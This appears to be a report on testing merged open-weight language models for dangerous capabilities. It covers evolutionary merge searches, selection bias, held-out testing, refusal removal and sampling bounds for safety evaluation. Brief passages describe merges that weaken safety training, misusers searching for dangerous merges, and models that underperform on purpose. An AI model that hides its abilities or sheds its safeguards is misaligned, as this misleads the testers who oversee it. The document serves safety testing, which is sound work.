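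| Model | Japanese mathematics | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE with TIES, standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tuned parent | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| DARE with TIES, searched settings | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Searched stack of Abel and the Japanese parent | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Searched stack of the 52.0% merge and the Japanese parent | 55.2 | 66.2 |

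The search's contribution is clearest in the two rows for DARE with TIES, which use the same parents and merging method. Tuning the settings raised the score by 16.8 points. The 52.0% merge also did better on general Japanese than any parent, although the search did not optimize for that.

In the winning recipe, the three weights were similar and added up to nearly 2, so the merge amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them. The Japanese parent had by far the highest density. Akiba and colleagues suggest this is because its developers had trained it on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Japanese text. Such long training changes the weights a lot, and Yu and colleagues had found that DARE works poorly on large changes. CMA-ES found a suitable setting using only the scores. The team also tried separate settings for different groups of layers, but this didn't notably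 improve the results, which they attributed to the small number of problems.

For comparison, they fine-tuned each parent on the same 1,069 problems, adjusting either all its weights or a small add-on. The results ranged from 19.2% to 43.2%, and general Japanese ability usually got worse. The training was light, so these results don't show that merging beats fine-tuning in general. The comparison was also uneven because a merge draws on all the training that went into its parents, including 100 billion tokens of Japanese training that whoever runs the search doesn't have to repeat.

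### Searching over layers

To search over layer stacks with CMA-ES, Akiba and colleagues had to represent yes-or-no choices as numbers. They gave each of the 192 entries in their list of layers a number, and the merged model included the layer if the number was positive. They set the initial numbers so that the stack behaved almost exactly like one of its parents. The search could then add and remove layers gradually, without wasting trials on stacks that produced nonsense. It scored 12,800 candidates, 128 in each of 100 generations, on batches of 200 problems.

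A layer in a stack may receive signals from a layer it has never followed, so the search also tuned a scaling factor for each such jump. Setting these factors to 1 in the finished model lowered its performance by more than 20 percent. The best stack ran through nearly all the layers of the merge that scored 52.0%, then alternated between that merge and the Japanese parent. It solved eight more of the 250 problems than the merge did, a gain of 3.2 points that is small enough to be partly luck.

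Akiba and colleagues repeated the experiment with two 13-billion-parameter models based on Llama 2. The Japanese parent scored 13.2% and the mathematics parent, MetaMath, 8.0%. Blending their weights gave 31.2%, and stacking the layers of the blend with those of the Japanese parent gave 34.0%. Without the scaling factors, that stack scored 26.4%, less than the blend alone. Stacking the two original parents gave 23.2% in one order and 12.8% in the other. All these merges scored below the smaller ones because their parents were weaker at mathematics. MetaMath solved 72.3% of the English problems, compared with 83.2% for WizardMath.

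One of the 13-billion-parameter stacks left out layer 30 of MetaMath. When Akiba and colleagues removed only that layer from MetaMath itself, its score rose from 8.0% to 10%. The gain was only five problems, but it suggests that some of the benefit of stacking comes from dropping a layer that hurts performance on the task, which doesn't require a second parent.

In these experiments, people who knew the task had chosen the parents. The test mentioned earlier, which added irrelevant models such as German, Spanish, Arabic and biomedical versions of Mistral, indicates how much this mattered. Adding one or two of them lowered the score from 50.0% to 46.8%, and adding four lowered it to 48.4%, but differences this small could be due to chance on 250 problems. With all eight added, the merge still scored well above the best parent, although the search had to tune 22 numbers instead of six. A search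 can therefore help someone who has only a rough idea of which parents are useful.

The method also worked for a model that answers questions about pictures. Akiba and colleagues merged the language part of an English image model with the Japanese model. On 50 questions about Japanese scenes, graded by overlap with reference answers, the English model scored 41.1, a TIES merge with standard settings scored 46.5, and the searched merge scored 51.2. Minut and colleagues later repeated the mathematics experiment on a small scale, with one mathematics parent, one Japanese parent and 100 problems for scoring. Their merge was 10% to 20% more accurate than either parent.

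### Darwin Family

By 2026, developers were running such searches on much stronger models. *Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong et al., 2026) reports eight merged models with 4 to 35 billion parameters from the South Korean company VIDRAFT. Each recipe combines two parents using 14 numbers. One number sets the overall balance between the parents, and six adjust it for different groups of layers. Three more adjust it for attention, which passes information between the words of a text, for the feed-forward parts, which process each word separately, and for the embeddings, which turn words into numbers. Two numbers set the densities, and one mixes two merging methods. The last, τ, determines how much the recipe relies on a diagnosis of the parents.

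The diagnosis estimates how important each block of weights is for reasoning. Half of the estimate comes from statistics of the weights. The other half comes from running 123 short prompts and measuring how differently the model responds internally to reasoning problems and to everyday questions. If a block looks more important in parent B than in parent A, the diagnosis assigns B a larger share of it. The final share is

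r = τ·r_diagnosis + (1 − τ)·r_recipe

If the diagnosis gives B a share of 0.8 in a block and the recipe gives it 0.4, a τ of 0.556 gives B a share of 0.62. The search tunes τ together with the other 13 numbers.

The search has two phases. The first goes through 20 generations of 50 recipes, estimating their quality with little compute and without building any complete model. The second builds the most promising merges and scores them on reasoning benchmarks for another 5 to 10 generations.

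The main result is Darwin-27B-Opus, a merge of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and an open-weight model fine-tuned on reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the parents scored 85.5% and 86.2%, a simple average of their weights scored 86.1%, and the searched merge scored 86.9%. In April 2026 it ranked sixth of 1,252 models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The merge also beat both parents on seven of eight other benchmarks, by as much as 3.9 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its lead of 0.7 points over the better parent on GPQA Diamond corresponds to one or two questions. Kim and colleagues averaged 30 runs, which reduces the noise from sampling answers, but they also picked their finalists by scores on reasoning benchmarks, which may inflate the winner's score.

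The second parent also matters for capability tests. Although nobody outside Anthropic can merge Claude's weights, people can train an open model on Claude's answers and then merge that model with others. A merge may therefore gain some of a closed model's capabilities.

Kim and colleagues credit much of the gain to the diagnosis. The merge scored 84.4%, lower than either parent, when they switched the diagnosis off by setting τ to zero. It scored 85.6% when they set τ to one, so that the diagnosis alone determined the shares. However, they kept the other 13 numbers fixed, and the search had tuned those for a τ of 0.556. A new search without the diagnosis might have found better values for them, so the comparison probably overstates the diagnosis's benefit.

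Across three model sizes, the winning recipes took most of the attention weights from the original model and most of the feed-forward weights from the specialised one. If this pattern holds for other models, later searches could start close to a good recipe and need fewer trials.

VIDRAFT also used merges as parents. Darwin-4B-David, whose parents include an earlier Darwin merge, scored 85.0% on GPQA Diamond, though apparently by a majority vote over eight answers per question. For the next generation, VIDRAFT merged it with a Qwen model of a different architecture, and the result scored about 60%. Because the tests and the parents differed, we can't tell from these scores whether further generations of merging keep raising ability.

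### Learning to propose recipes

CMA-ES improves its recipes through random draws. In *EvoGM*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train small neural networks to propose the changes instead. Their search starts with an even merge of all parents, each parent on its own, and some random recipes. It scores these and labels the top 30% as winners and the rest as losers. One network learns to turn a losing recipe into something close to the average winner. A second network learns the reverse, and the training penalises the pair if a recipe that goes through both comes back changed. This keeps the first network from mapping every recipe to the same point. The first network then turns the current recipes into new ones, which the search builds and scores. After several such steps, the best merges replace the original parents, and a new round begins.

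Jiang and colleagues tested the method on ten fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, using eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. They searched for a separate merge for each benchmark and also for a single merge that did well on all eight. The table gives the average scores on the test questions. The best single parent appears to have been chosen separately for each benchmark.

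| | A merge for each benchmark | One merge for all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Best single parent for each benchmark | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| CMA-ES | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| EvoGM | 41.9 | 35.5 |

When EvoGM optimized for one benchmark at a time, its merges beat the best parent by 4.6 points on average. The gains were largest on grade-school mathematics (43.4% against 32.5%) and on problems about networks of connected points (53.7% against 37.6%). When a single merge had to serve all eight benchmarks, both searches fell short of the best parents.

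The advantage almost disappeared with stronger models. With ten versions of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, EvoGM averaged 60.3% and the best single parents averaged 60.0%. EvoGM was ahead by 4.1 points on grade-school mathematics but behind by 5.8 on a test that combines facts from several fields. Since every parent was among the starting recipes, the search could have returned the best one unchanged. But it scored recipes on only 200 questions per benchmark, and the recipe that did best on those was not always the better model.

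Using merges as new parents doesn't always help. Jiang and colleagues applied the same two-round schedule to a competing search method based on particle swarms, in which candidates move towards the best positions found so far. Its average score on the smaller models fell from 40.2% to 34.3%.

In *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the score to also reward models with more zero weights. Their search merges random pairs of models, and each merge replaces an existing model if it scores higher. The search also sets small weights to zero, which leaves room for the other model's changes when two models are merged. They merged a mathematics version and a multilingual version of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The merge scored 79.8% on mathematics, compared with 74.2% for plain averaging, but only 17.0% on the multilingual test, where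 plain averaging scored 18.5%.

### Where search has helped most

Searches have gained most from parents with complementary skills. Akiba and colleagues' best merge beat its best parent by 25 points, while Darwin-27B-Opus gained less than one. The Darwin parents already scored near the top of the scale, which left less room for improvement, but they were also similar to each other. Kim and colleagues report little or no gain when both parents have the same abilities and make the same mistakes, and add that a search can't recover a skill both parents lack. A tester choosing parents should therefore look for models that are strong where the new one is weak.

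In each of Kim and colleagues' strongest merges, the parents share a base model, but a shared base doesn't guarantee that models will merge well. Zhang and colleagues left out Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, because its long additional training had made it less compatible with other models built on the same base. Akiba and colleagues found that their scaling factors for layer stacks stopped working when one parent had been fine-tuned for much longer. Specialists with the most extra training may have the most to contribute to a merge, but they are harder to combine with other models.

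An automated search needs a goal that software can measure easily and repeatedly. Akiba and colleagues could mark more than a million answers because a program can check whether a number is correct and whether text is in Japanese. Multiple-choice questions about biology are just as easy to mark, but nobody could repeat a laboratory trial for each of a thousand merges. A search for the most dangerous merge would therefore have to rely on a proxy test, and it would find the merge that scores highest on that test, which may not be the most dangerous one.

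## When a higher score means a more capable model

The top-scoring merge in a search may have a combination of skills that no single parent had. Its score may also be high because it refused fewer questions, gave more answers in the required format, or happened to do well on the questions used to select it. The table gives a check for each explanation.

| Explanation | Check | Result if the explanation is right |
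|---|---|---|
| Luck | Test the merge and its parents on new questions | The merge's lead shrinks |
| Form | Mark the content of each answer and ignore its format and language | The lead shrinks |
| Fewer refusals | Remove refusals from all the models and test again | The lead shrinks |
| Combined skills | Make all three checks | A lead remains |

Suppose a merge scores 60 in the search and its best parent scores 40. On new questions they score 56 and 40. Marking answers only on content gives 57 and 46, and removing refusals as well gives 59 and 54. Luck accounts for 4 points of the original 20-point lead, answer format for 5 and refusals for 6, which leaves 5 points for combined skills. The split depends somewhat on the order of the checks, because a refusal is also an answer in the wrong format.

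### New skills and the form of the answer

The Japanese mathematics experiment is a difficult case because its scores depended on the language of the answer as well as on mathematical ability. Akiba and colleagues gave no credit for answers in English. WizardMath, one of the parents, scored 18.4% under this rule but 83.2% on the English test that the 250 Japanese problems came from. At that rate it would solve about 208 of the 250 in English, while the searched merge solved 130 in Japanese. These scores are not evidence that the merge is better at mathematics than WizardMath. The merge gained the ability to use much of WizardMath's mathematics on Japanese questions.

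Fine-tuning results fit this reading. When Akiba and colleagues trained a small add-on for WizardMath on 1,069 Japanese problems, the model's score rose from 18.4% to 43.2%. It probably learned little new mathematics from so few problems and gained mostly by handling Japanese better.

Akiba and colleagues also examined problems that one of their layer stacks, built from two 13-billion-parameter models, solved and its mathematics parent did not. Sometimes the parent had reasoned correctly but in English, so the stack improved only the form of the answer. In other cases the parent had written in Japanese but misinterpreted the problem or made a reasoning error. The stack did better at the task in these cases, apparently because the layers from the Japanese model helped it interpret the question. They do not report how often each case occurred, and they analyzed only the layer stack in this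 way, not the merge that scored 52.0%.

The total scores don't show whether that merge solved any problem that all its parents missed. The three parents solved 24, 46 and 75 of the 250 problems, so between them they may have solved as many as 145 different ones. A chart of the individual problems includes some that only the merged models solved, but the parents had attempted them only in Japanese. To measure new mathematical ability, a tester would also give the parents the English originals, grade only the final number, and count the problems that the merge solves and every parent still misses.

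The best evidence of combined skills is that the merged models found by search correctly answered a handful of questions that need both arithmetic and knowledge of Japanese culture. Akiba and colleagues argue that an English mathematics model would probably get these questions wrong even if they were translated, because it lacks the cultural facts. These are selected examples, so they show that such combinations occur but not how often.

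Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how much of a gain came from answer format, using a method other than merging. They made thousands of versions of a model by adding small random numbers to all of its weights, then kept the 50 that scored best on a set of training questions. Those 50 models voted on each answer. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the vote solved 86.7% of 1,319 grade-school problems, including many that the unchanged model had missed. On 19.0% of all the problems, the unchanged model had found the right number but had not written it after the required marker, and on another 12.3% its number was wrong. Format therefore accounted for about three fifths of the gain. A tester could make the same comparison for a merge by marking the stored answers a second time.

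A score can also rise because a model guesses better. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on a test of classifying chemical reactions. Two Qwen models went from 6.3% and 7.0% to exactly 31.9%, the score for always naming the most common class. A tester can catch this by comparing the merge's score with the best score possible from giving the same answer every time.

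Gains in form matter little if the user can read an answer in the wrong format or translate it from English, because that user could already make full use of the parent model's ability. They matter more when a model works on its own. If software has to carry out the model's commands, a model that can't write them in the required form can't do the task.

### Refusals

Dangerous-capability tests usually count a refusal as a wrong answer, so a merged model that refuses less often scores higher even if its knowledge is the same. Merging can unintentionally weaken safety training, as it did in some of Wang and colleagues' merges.

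*The Safety Gap Toolkit* is free software for measuring a model's abilities separately from its refusals. It defines the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. The accompanying study tested biochemical and cyber capabilities in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap widens as models get larger. Comparisons that leave refusals in are therefore likely to be most misleading for the largest models. The toolkit also measures refusal rates and text quality, so testers can check that removing the safeguards worked and did not damage the model.

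Suppose a parent model scores 30 as released and 48 with its refusals removed, while a merge scores 47 and 49 in the same two tests. The merge's lead falls from 17 points to 1 once neither model refuses, so merging has removed the refusals and added almost no ability. The merge is still dangerous, but a misuser could have reached nearly the same level by removing the parent's refusals. A tester who measures the parent without refusals before release has already accounted for that danger.

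Some models may also underperform without openly refusing, because their training taught them to do badly on certain tasks. Changing the weights might undo this effect and reveal ability the model already had. Gan and Isola considered this explanation for their own results and rejected it, because random changes also improved a base model whose public training data and methods include nothing that would teach it to underperform. For other models, a tester can't always rule this explanation out.

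### The arithmetic of luck

Selection bias is the overestimate that arises when someone picks the top scorer of many and reports the score that put it on top. Imagine 1,000 merges that would each get half of all possible questions right, and give each merge its own random set of 1,069 questions, the number in Akiba and colleagues' search. With accuracy p and n questions, the scores have a standard deviation of

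s = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/1,069) = 1.53 percentage points

Most merges score within two points of 50%, but the search returns the highest score. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and this figure rises with the number of draws. With a standard deviation of 1.53 points, the top-scoring merge would therefore score 3.24 × 1.53 = 5.0 points too high on average, even though all the merges are equally able.

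The bias grows slowly with the number of merges. Let M be the largest of the N errors Z₁, …, Z_N. For any positive number t, e^(tM) is one of the terms e^(tZ_i), so it can't exceed their sum. Each term has a mean of e^(t²s²/2) if the errors follow a bell curve, which gives E[e^(tM)] ≤ N·e^(t²s²/2). Since e^(tE[M]) is never larger than E[e^(tM)], taking logarithms gives

E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + ts²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln N). For 1,000 merges this upper limit is 5.7 points, slightly more than the 5.0 calculated above. The table gives the expected bias, in percentage points, for other cases with a true accuracy of 50%.

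| Merges compared | 200 questions | 1,069 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 2.7 |

In a real search, all the merges answer the same questions, which reduces the bias. An unusually easy set raises every score together and puts no merge ahead. Only questions that some merges get right and others get wrong can do that. Suppose any two equally able merges differ in this way on a share d of the questions. The gap between their scores then has a variance of d/n, half of it from each merge, so the expected bias of the winner is

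bias ≈ m·√(d/(2n))

Merges that answer independently with 50% accuracy differ on half of the questions, so the bias is again 5.0 points. If merges differ on only 5% of the questions, the bias falls to 1.6 points. Recipes with similar settings produce merges with similar answers, so the bias in Akiba and colleagues' search was probably well below 5 points.

In practice, merges also differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If true ability has a standard deviation of τ across merges and luck has a standard deviation of s, then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of a merge's lead over the average merge is real. That fraction is half when τ and s are both 1.5 points, and nine tenths when τ is 4.5 points and s is still 1.5. Luck matters most when the candidates are nearly equal in ability, as they are late in a search or when the parents are very similar.

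Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues measured selection bias directly in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026). They searched for better versions of a single model by changing its weights along 64 random directions, and scored 200 candidates on 200 grade-school problems. Among the weaker three quarters of the candidates, those with higher search scores were also more accurate on new problems. Above about 80%, search scores kept rising, to 88%, but accuracy on new problems from the same pool stayed at about 79%. They estimated the gap for the best candidates at eight points. That is almost exactly the 7.9 points expected from picking the best of 200 independent candidates with a true accuracy of 79%, so testing every candidate on the same questions seems to have done little to reduce the bias, possibly because this search builds on earlier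 high scores, including lucky ones.

A stronger search can make the problem worse. Cendra and colleagues compared methods on competition mathematics with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Their own method had the highest search score, 44.6%, but the lowest test score, 28.6%, which was below the unchanged model's 30.7%. None of the methods had found a better model to select, so the search instead fitted the particular questions it used.

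### Testing on new questions

The remedy is a held-out test. The tester sets some questions aside, runs the search on the rest, settles on the winning recipe, and only then scores that merge on the held-out questions. Because these questions played no part in choosing the recipe, luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

Akiba and colleagues tested their merge in this way. Its lead of 22 points over the best parent is about five times the standard error of the difference, so luck can't explain it. Their layer-stacking results are less reliable because they tried the parents in every order and reported the best scores, which brings back some selection bias. The best stack's extra 3.2 points are about equal to the standard error of a single score on 250 problems.

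Kim and colleagues don't describe testing Darwin-27B-Opus on questions separate from those used to select it. If the merge and its better parent differ on 5% of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the standard error of the difference is √(0.05/198), or 1.6 points, more than twice the merge's lead of 0.7 points. Picking the highest-scoring of several merges could also produce a lead of this size. If ten merges were exactly as able as the better parent, and any two of them differed on 5% of the questions, the highest scorer would on average score 1.7 points above its true ability. Averaging 30 runs doesn't remove this error, because every run uses the same 198 questions. With the same 5% difference, a held-out test would need about 4,000 questions for a 0.7-point lead to equal two standard errors.

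Another of Kim and colleagues' results suggests that merging these parents does bring a small real gain. A plain average of the two beat both of them on seven of the eight other benchmarks, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. That merge wasn't picked from many candidates by a search, so selection bias can't explain its higher scores.

Dangerous-capability tests may have too few questions to split. Halving a test of 200 questions leaves 100 for confirmation. If the merge and its parent differ on 20% of these, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 4.5 points, so only a lead of at least about 9 points could be distinguished from noise. Using more questions in the search also helps, because the search then picks better models. When Cendra and colleagues increased the number from 200 to 1,000, the best of nine runs rose from 71.0% to 73.5% on held-out problems and the worst from about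 68.2% to 70.6%. In another variant, they used a search rule that allows for noise and chose the winner by the surrogate's prediction, which gives less weight to a single lucky score. These changes together raised the worst run to 71%.

Held-out questions lose their value with repeated use. If a tester tries ten winning merges on them and reports the best, the questions have become part of the search. The same error can occur on a larger scale with public leaderboards. Akiba and colleagues describe an experiment called Automerger, which merges random pairs of the top 20 models on a leaderboard. Merges that do well join the leaderboard and can then be merged again. Akiba and colleagues predict that the resulting models will overfit the leaderboard's tests.

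### The dispute over neural thickets

Researchers disagree about how common stronger models are near a given model. Gan and Isola argue that a large pre-trained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists. In Qwen2.5 models, the share of random weight changes that improved a task's score rose steadily with model size. Changes that helped with one task tended to hurt others. If they are right, people can find better specialists without training or a second model to merge with.

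Dufour and colleagues reproduced the higher scores without changing the weights. They kept a 7-billion-parameter model frozen and gave each copy a fixed random bias toward some words over others. As in the original method, they then took a vote among the 50 copies that did best on 200 questions. This raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random weight changes with the same number of candidates. When they used the original study's settings, with 5,000 candidates for each method, the two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. A vote among 50 varied answers from the unchanged model reached 77.7%. Dufour and colleagues conclude that variety, selection and voting can produce the gains without any special structure in the weights, although they don't rule out that such structure exists.

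A single changed model did much worse than the vote. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number using arithmetic, Dufour and colleagues' best single model gained 11 points on the questions used to select it and 2.4 points on new ones.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, counted how many such finds also do well on new questions. For each of 18 models, they made 300 random changes at each of several noise levels, kept the 20 changed models that scored best on 32 grade-school problems, and tested those on 64 others. On average, 20% of them still gained at least 10 points. The share was 87% for two models but at most 3% for ten. A high failure rate is expected, because the best of 300 independent candidates with a true accuracy of 50% would score about 25 points too high by chance on 32 questions.

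How the winner of a search is chosen also affected a comparison of search methods. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař compared a search along a few directions with a wider one on four sets of Countdown puzzles. When the winner was chosen before the test, the narrower search did better on two sets and worse on the other two. Choosing the winner by test score gave stronger results, but nobody can do that in practice.

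The arithmetic of selection applies fully to merging, since it depends on the number of candidates, the number of questions, and how much the candidates' answers differ. The merge behind the Japanese mathematics result was a single model that gave one answer to each problem, so the objection about voting doesn't apply to it. The objection would apply if a merge voted over several of its own answers and its parents did not.

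Random changes to a model's weights, unlike task vectors, do not come from training. When Dufour and colleagues averaged the weights of their 50 best randomly changed models, the result solved 68.4% of Countdown puzzles, barely more than the unchanged model's 66.6%. Having the models vote on answers solved more than 90%. The 50 changes were almost perpendicular to one another, so averaging them would leave a change only about a seventh as long. By contrast, when Ilharco and colleagues merged eight image models, each trained for a different task, the merged model kept most of their accuracy. Evidence that random changes add little to a single model is therefore weak evidence about merges of trained models.

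### Errors in both directions

When luck raises a merge's score, the merge looks more dangerous than it is, and retesting it on new questions corrects the error. Testers who stop the search too early will underestimate how dangerous the worst merge is, and they can't correct that estimate by retesting the highest-scoring merge they found.

Cendra and colleagues ran ten searches for a model better at Countdown, starting from a 3-billion-parameter model that solved 15.5% of the test puzzles. One search found a version that solved 34.5%. The search with the next-highest search score produced a version that solved 21.3%. Later runs never found the stronger region again, even when they used the same directions, and random sampling with up to 1,000 candidates never produced a model that good. A tester who had run only one of the other searches could have measured its winner correctly on new questions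 and still missed a much stronger model.

A safety tester should therefore retest any merge that scores above the threshold on new questions, and run the search longer or restart it if it finds nothing. A false alarm delays a release, but if the search misses a dangerous merge, the developer can't take back the released weights.

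## What testing a random sample of merges can show

To sample merges at random, a tester needs only a range of recipes and a rule for drawing from it, such as picking four of twelve parents at random and giving them equal weights. The tester doesn't have to guess which merges are dangerous, so a wrong guess can't bias the result. The tester can also use the sample to draw conclusions about merges they never built, with a known chance of error.

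### The 3/n bound

Let p be the probability that a merge drawn by the rule exceeds the danger threshold. If the rule gives every recipe the same chance, p is the share of recipes that are dangerous. One random merge stays below the threshold with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample becomes a 5% event:

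(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 = 2.996 and the bound is about 3/n. If the true share were above this bound, fewer than one in twenty random samples of n merges would be clean.

Medical researchers use the same formula when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use it to calculate how many patients a trial needs. In their example, a cancer drug damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. At least seven patients must take an added protective treatment without hearing loss before doctors can conclude, with 90% confidence, that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

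The bound also applies to published merging results. None of the 15 four-parent merges that Hitit and colleagues made from the larger Llama beat their fixed score for the best parent. With n = 15, up to 18% of all such merges could still beat it. Their samples with six, eight and ten parents also had no successes, and pooling all 60 merges lowers the bound to 5% across the four sizes. The bound covers only merges with equal weights, because they sampled no others.

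How much a clean sample shows depends on how well the test detects dangerous merges. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before relying on a report of none. If a capability test catches only half of the dangerous merges, perhaps because the others refuse to answer, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound is also weaker for any subset of the sample. If 40 of 300 clean merges have a certain programming model as a parent, up to 7% of merges with that parent could be dangerous.

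### A misuser who also draws at random

If tests of 300 randomly sampled merges find none that are dangerous, the share of dangerous merges could still be 1%. At that share, someone who then draws 1,000 merges at random from the same range has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, of drawing no dangerous ones.

To hold that person's chance of success to 5%, the share must satisfy (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.95, which means p can be at most 0.0000513, or about 1 in 19,500. A clean sample establishes this with 95% confidence only if (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 at that value of p, so

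n = 1,000 × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 1,000 × 58.4 ≈ 58,400

The tester therefore needs about 58 clean samples for every merge that the misuser can try.

| Merges the misuser draws | Chance of finding a dangerous one if the share is 1% | Clean samples needed to hold the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 584 |
| 100 | 63% | 5,840 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 58,400 |
| 10,000 | practically certain | 584,000 |

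This calculation is cautious because it assumes the highest share that the clean sample allows. A second calculation needs no threshold. If the tester draws n merges and the misuser draws M by the same rule, each of the n + M merges is equally likely to be the best, barring ties, so the probability that the misuser has the best one is M/(n + M). If the tester draws 300 and the misuser draws 1,000, that probability is 77%. If both draw the same number, it is 50%. Reducing it to 5% when the misuser draws 1,000 takes 19,000 draws by the tester.

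Random draws can also miss an ability that only a narrow range of weights produces. Gröger and colleagues compared 72 pairs of a model and a behaviour, which differed in how wide a region of nearby weights produces the behaviour. Random weight changes produced an improved version for 17% of the pairs with the widest regions and for none of those with the narrowest.

### The choice of distribution

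The bound holds only for the rule the tester used to draw merges. With twelve parents, one rule might give each of the 4,083 subsets of two or more parents the same chance, while another might first pick the number of parents at random and then the subset. A particular pair comes up on average once in 4,083 draws under the first rule and once in 726 under the second. A recipe outside the range the rule covers never comes up. The winning recipe in Akiba and colleagues' search had weights adding up to nearly 2, so a tester who scaled all weights to add up to 1 would have excluded it.

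The same problem arises when researchers estimate how often prompts cause a model to misbehave. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated random prompts by several rules, and their estimates varied substantially with the rule. They advise treating the estimates as a common standard for comparing models, not as the rates to expect in actual use.

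A misuser has no reason to sample recipes the way the tester does. Suppose the tester gives each of twelve parents a random weight between 0 and 1, and that a merge is dangerous only if parents A and B both have weights above 0.8 and the other ten have weights below 0.2. The share of dangerous recipes is 0.2¹², or about 4 in a billion, and 58,400 samples would probably all be clean. A misuser who learns from the parents' published descriptions that A and B have complementary skills can leave out the other ten. The share is then 0.2², or 4%, and 74 random draws give a 95% chance of finding a dangerous merge without a search algorithm.

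The pool of parents also changes after the test. If someone publishes a thirteenth parent, about half of the possible merges include it. None of the tester's 300 samples included that parent, so all the new merges could be dangerous, and the upper bound on the overall share rises from 1% to just over 50%. The tester can sample the new merges, but by then the developer has released the weights.

### Merges that people publish

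Instead of inventing a rule, a tester could draw from the thousands of merges that hobbyists have put on Hugging Face. This measures ordinary risk, the chance that someone who downloads a merge without seeking a dangerous model gets one anyway. If there were 5,000 published merges and a random 300 all scored below the threshold, about 50 of the 5,000 could still exceed it. To estimate the share of downloads that are dangerous, the tester could draw merges in proportion to their downloads.

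Published merges are poor evidence about deliberate misuse. People tend to publish merges that do well on popular benchmarks, which rarely measure dangerous skills, and someone who had built a dangerous merge on purpose would probably keep it private. An unreleased model also has no public merges to sample. Its developer could sample merges of an earlier model, but would have to assume that hobbyists will merge the new model with the same kinds of models and that it will respond to merging in the same way.

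### Extrapolating from the highest scores

The number of merges above a threshold doesn't show how close the others came. Suppose the threshold is 60 and that, in a sample of 300, one merge in ten scores above 40 and one in a hundred scores above 46. Evaluators can use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many draws, to predict the best score in a much larger sample from the top scores in this one.

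The simplest forecast assumes an exponential tail. If S(x) is the share of merges that score above x, then for high scores

ln S(x) ≈ ax + b

where a is negative. Setting S equal to 1/N gives the score that one merge in N exceeds, which is roughly the best score to expect from N draws:

Q(N) = −(ln N + b)/a

Each tenfold increase in the number of draws then adds the same number of points, here six. But tails with other shapes fit the same two observations. For four of them, the table shows the score that one merge in N exceeds.

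| Shape of the tail | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a ceiling at 51.2 | 40 | 46 | 48.8 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| Bell curve | 40 | 46 | 50.4 | 54.0 | 57.1 |
| Exponential | 40 | 46 | 52.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| Power law | 40 | 46 | 52.9 | 60.8 | 70.0 |

If test scores follow a power law, 10,000 random draws would probably produce a merge above the threshold, but if they follow a bell curve, even 100,000 probably would not. A sample of 300 contains only about three merges from the top 1%, too few to tell which distribution the scores follow.

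### Forecasts of rare model outputs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the exponential forecast to prompts. A model that seems safe in a test with 1,000 prompts may fail when millions of people use it, because some of their prompts will be more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour than any in the test. For each test prompt, Jones and colleagues measured the probability p that the model's response shows this behaviour. They converted p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities, and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores.

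Their main experiment used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of 250) for forecasts that assumed a bell curve. Their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while the bell-curve forecasts were too low in 72%.

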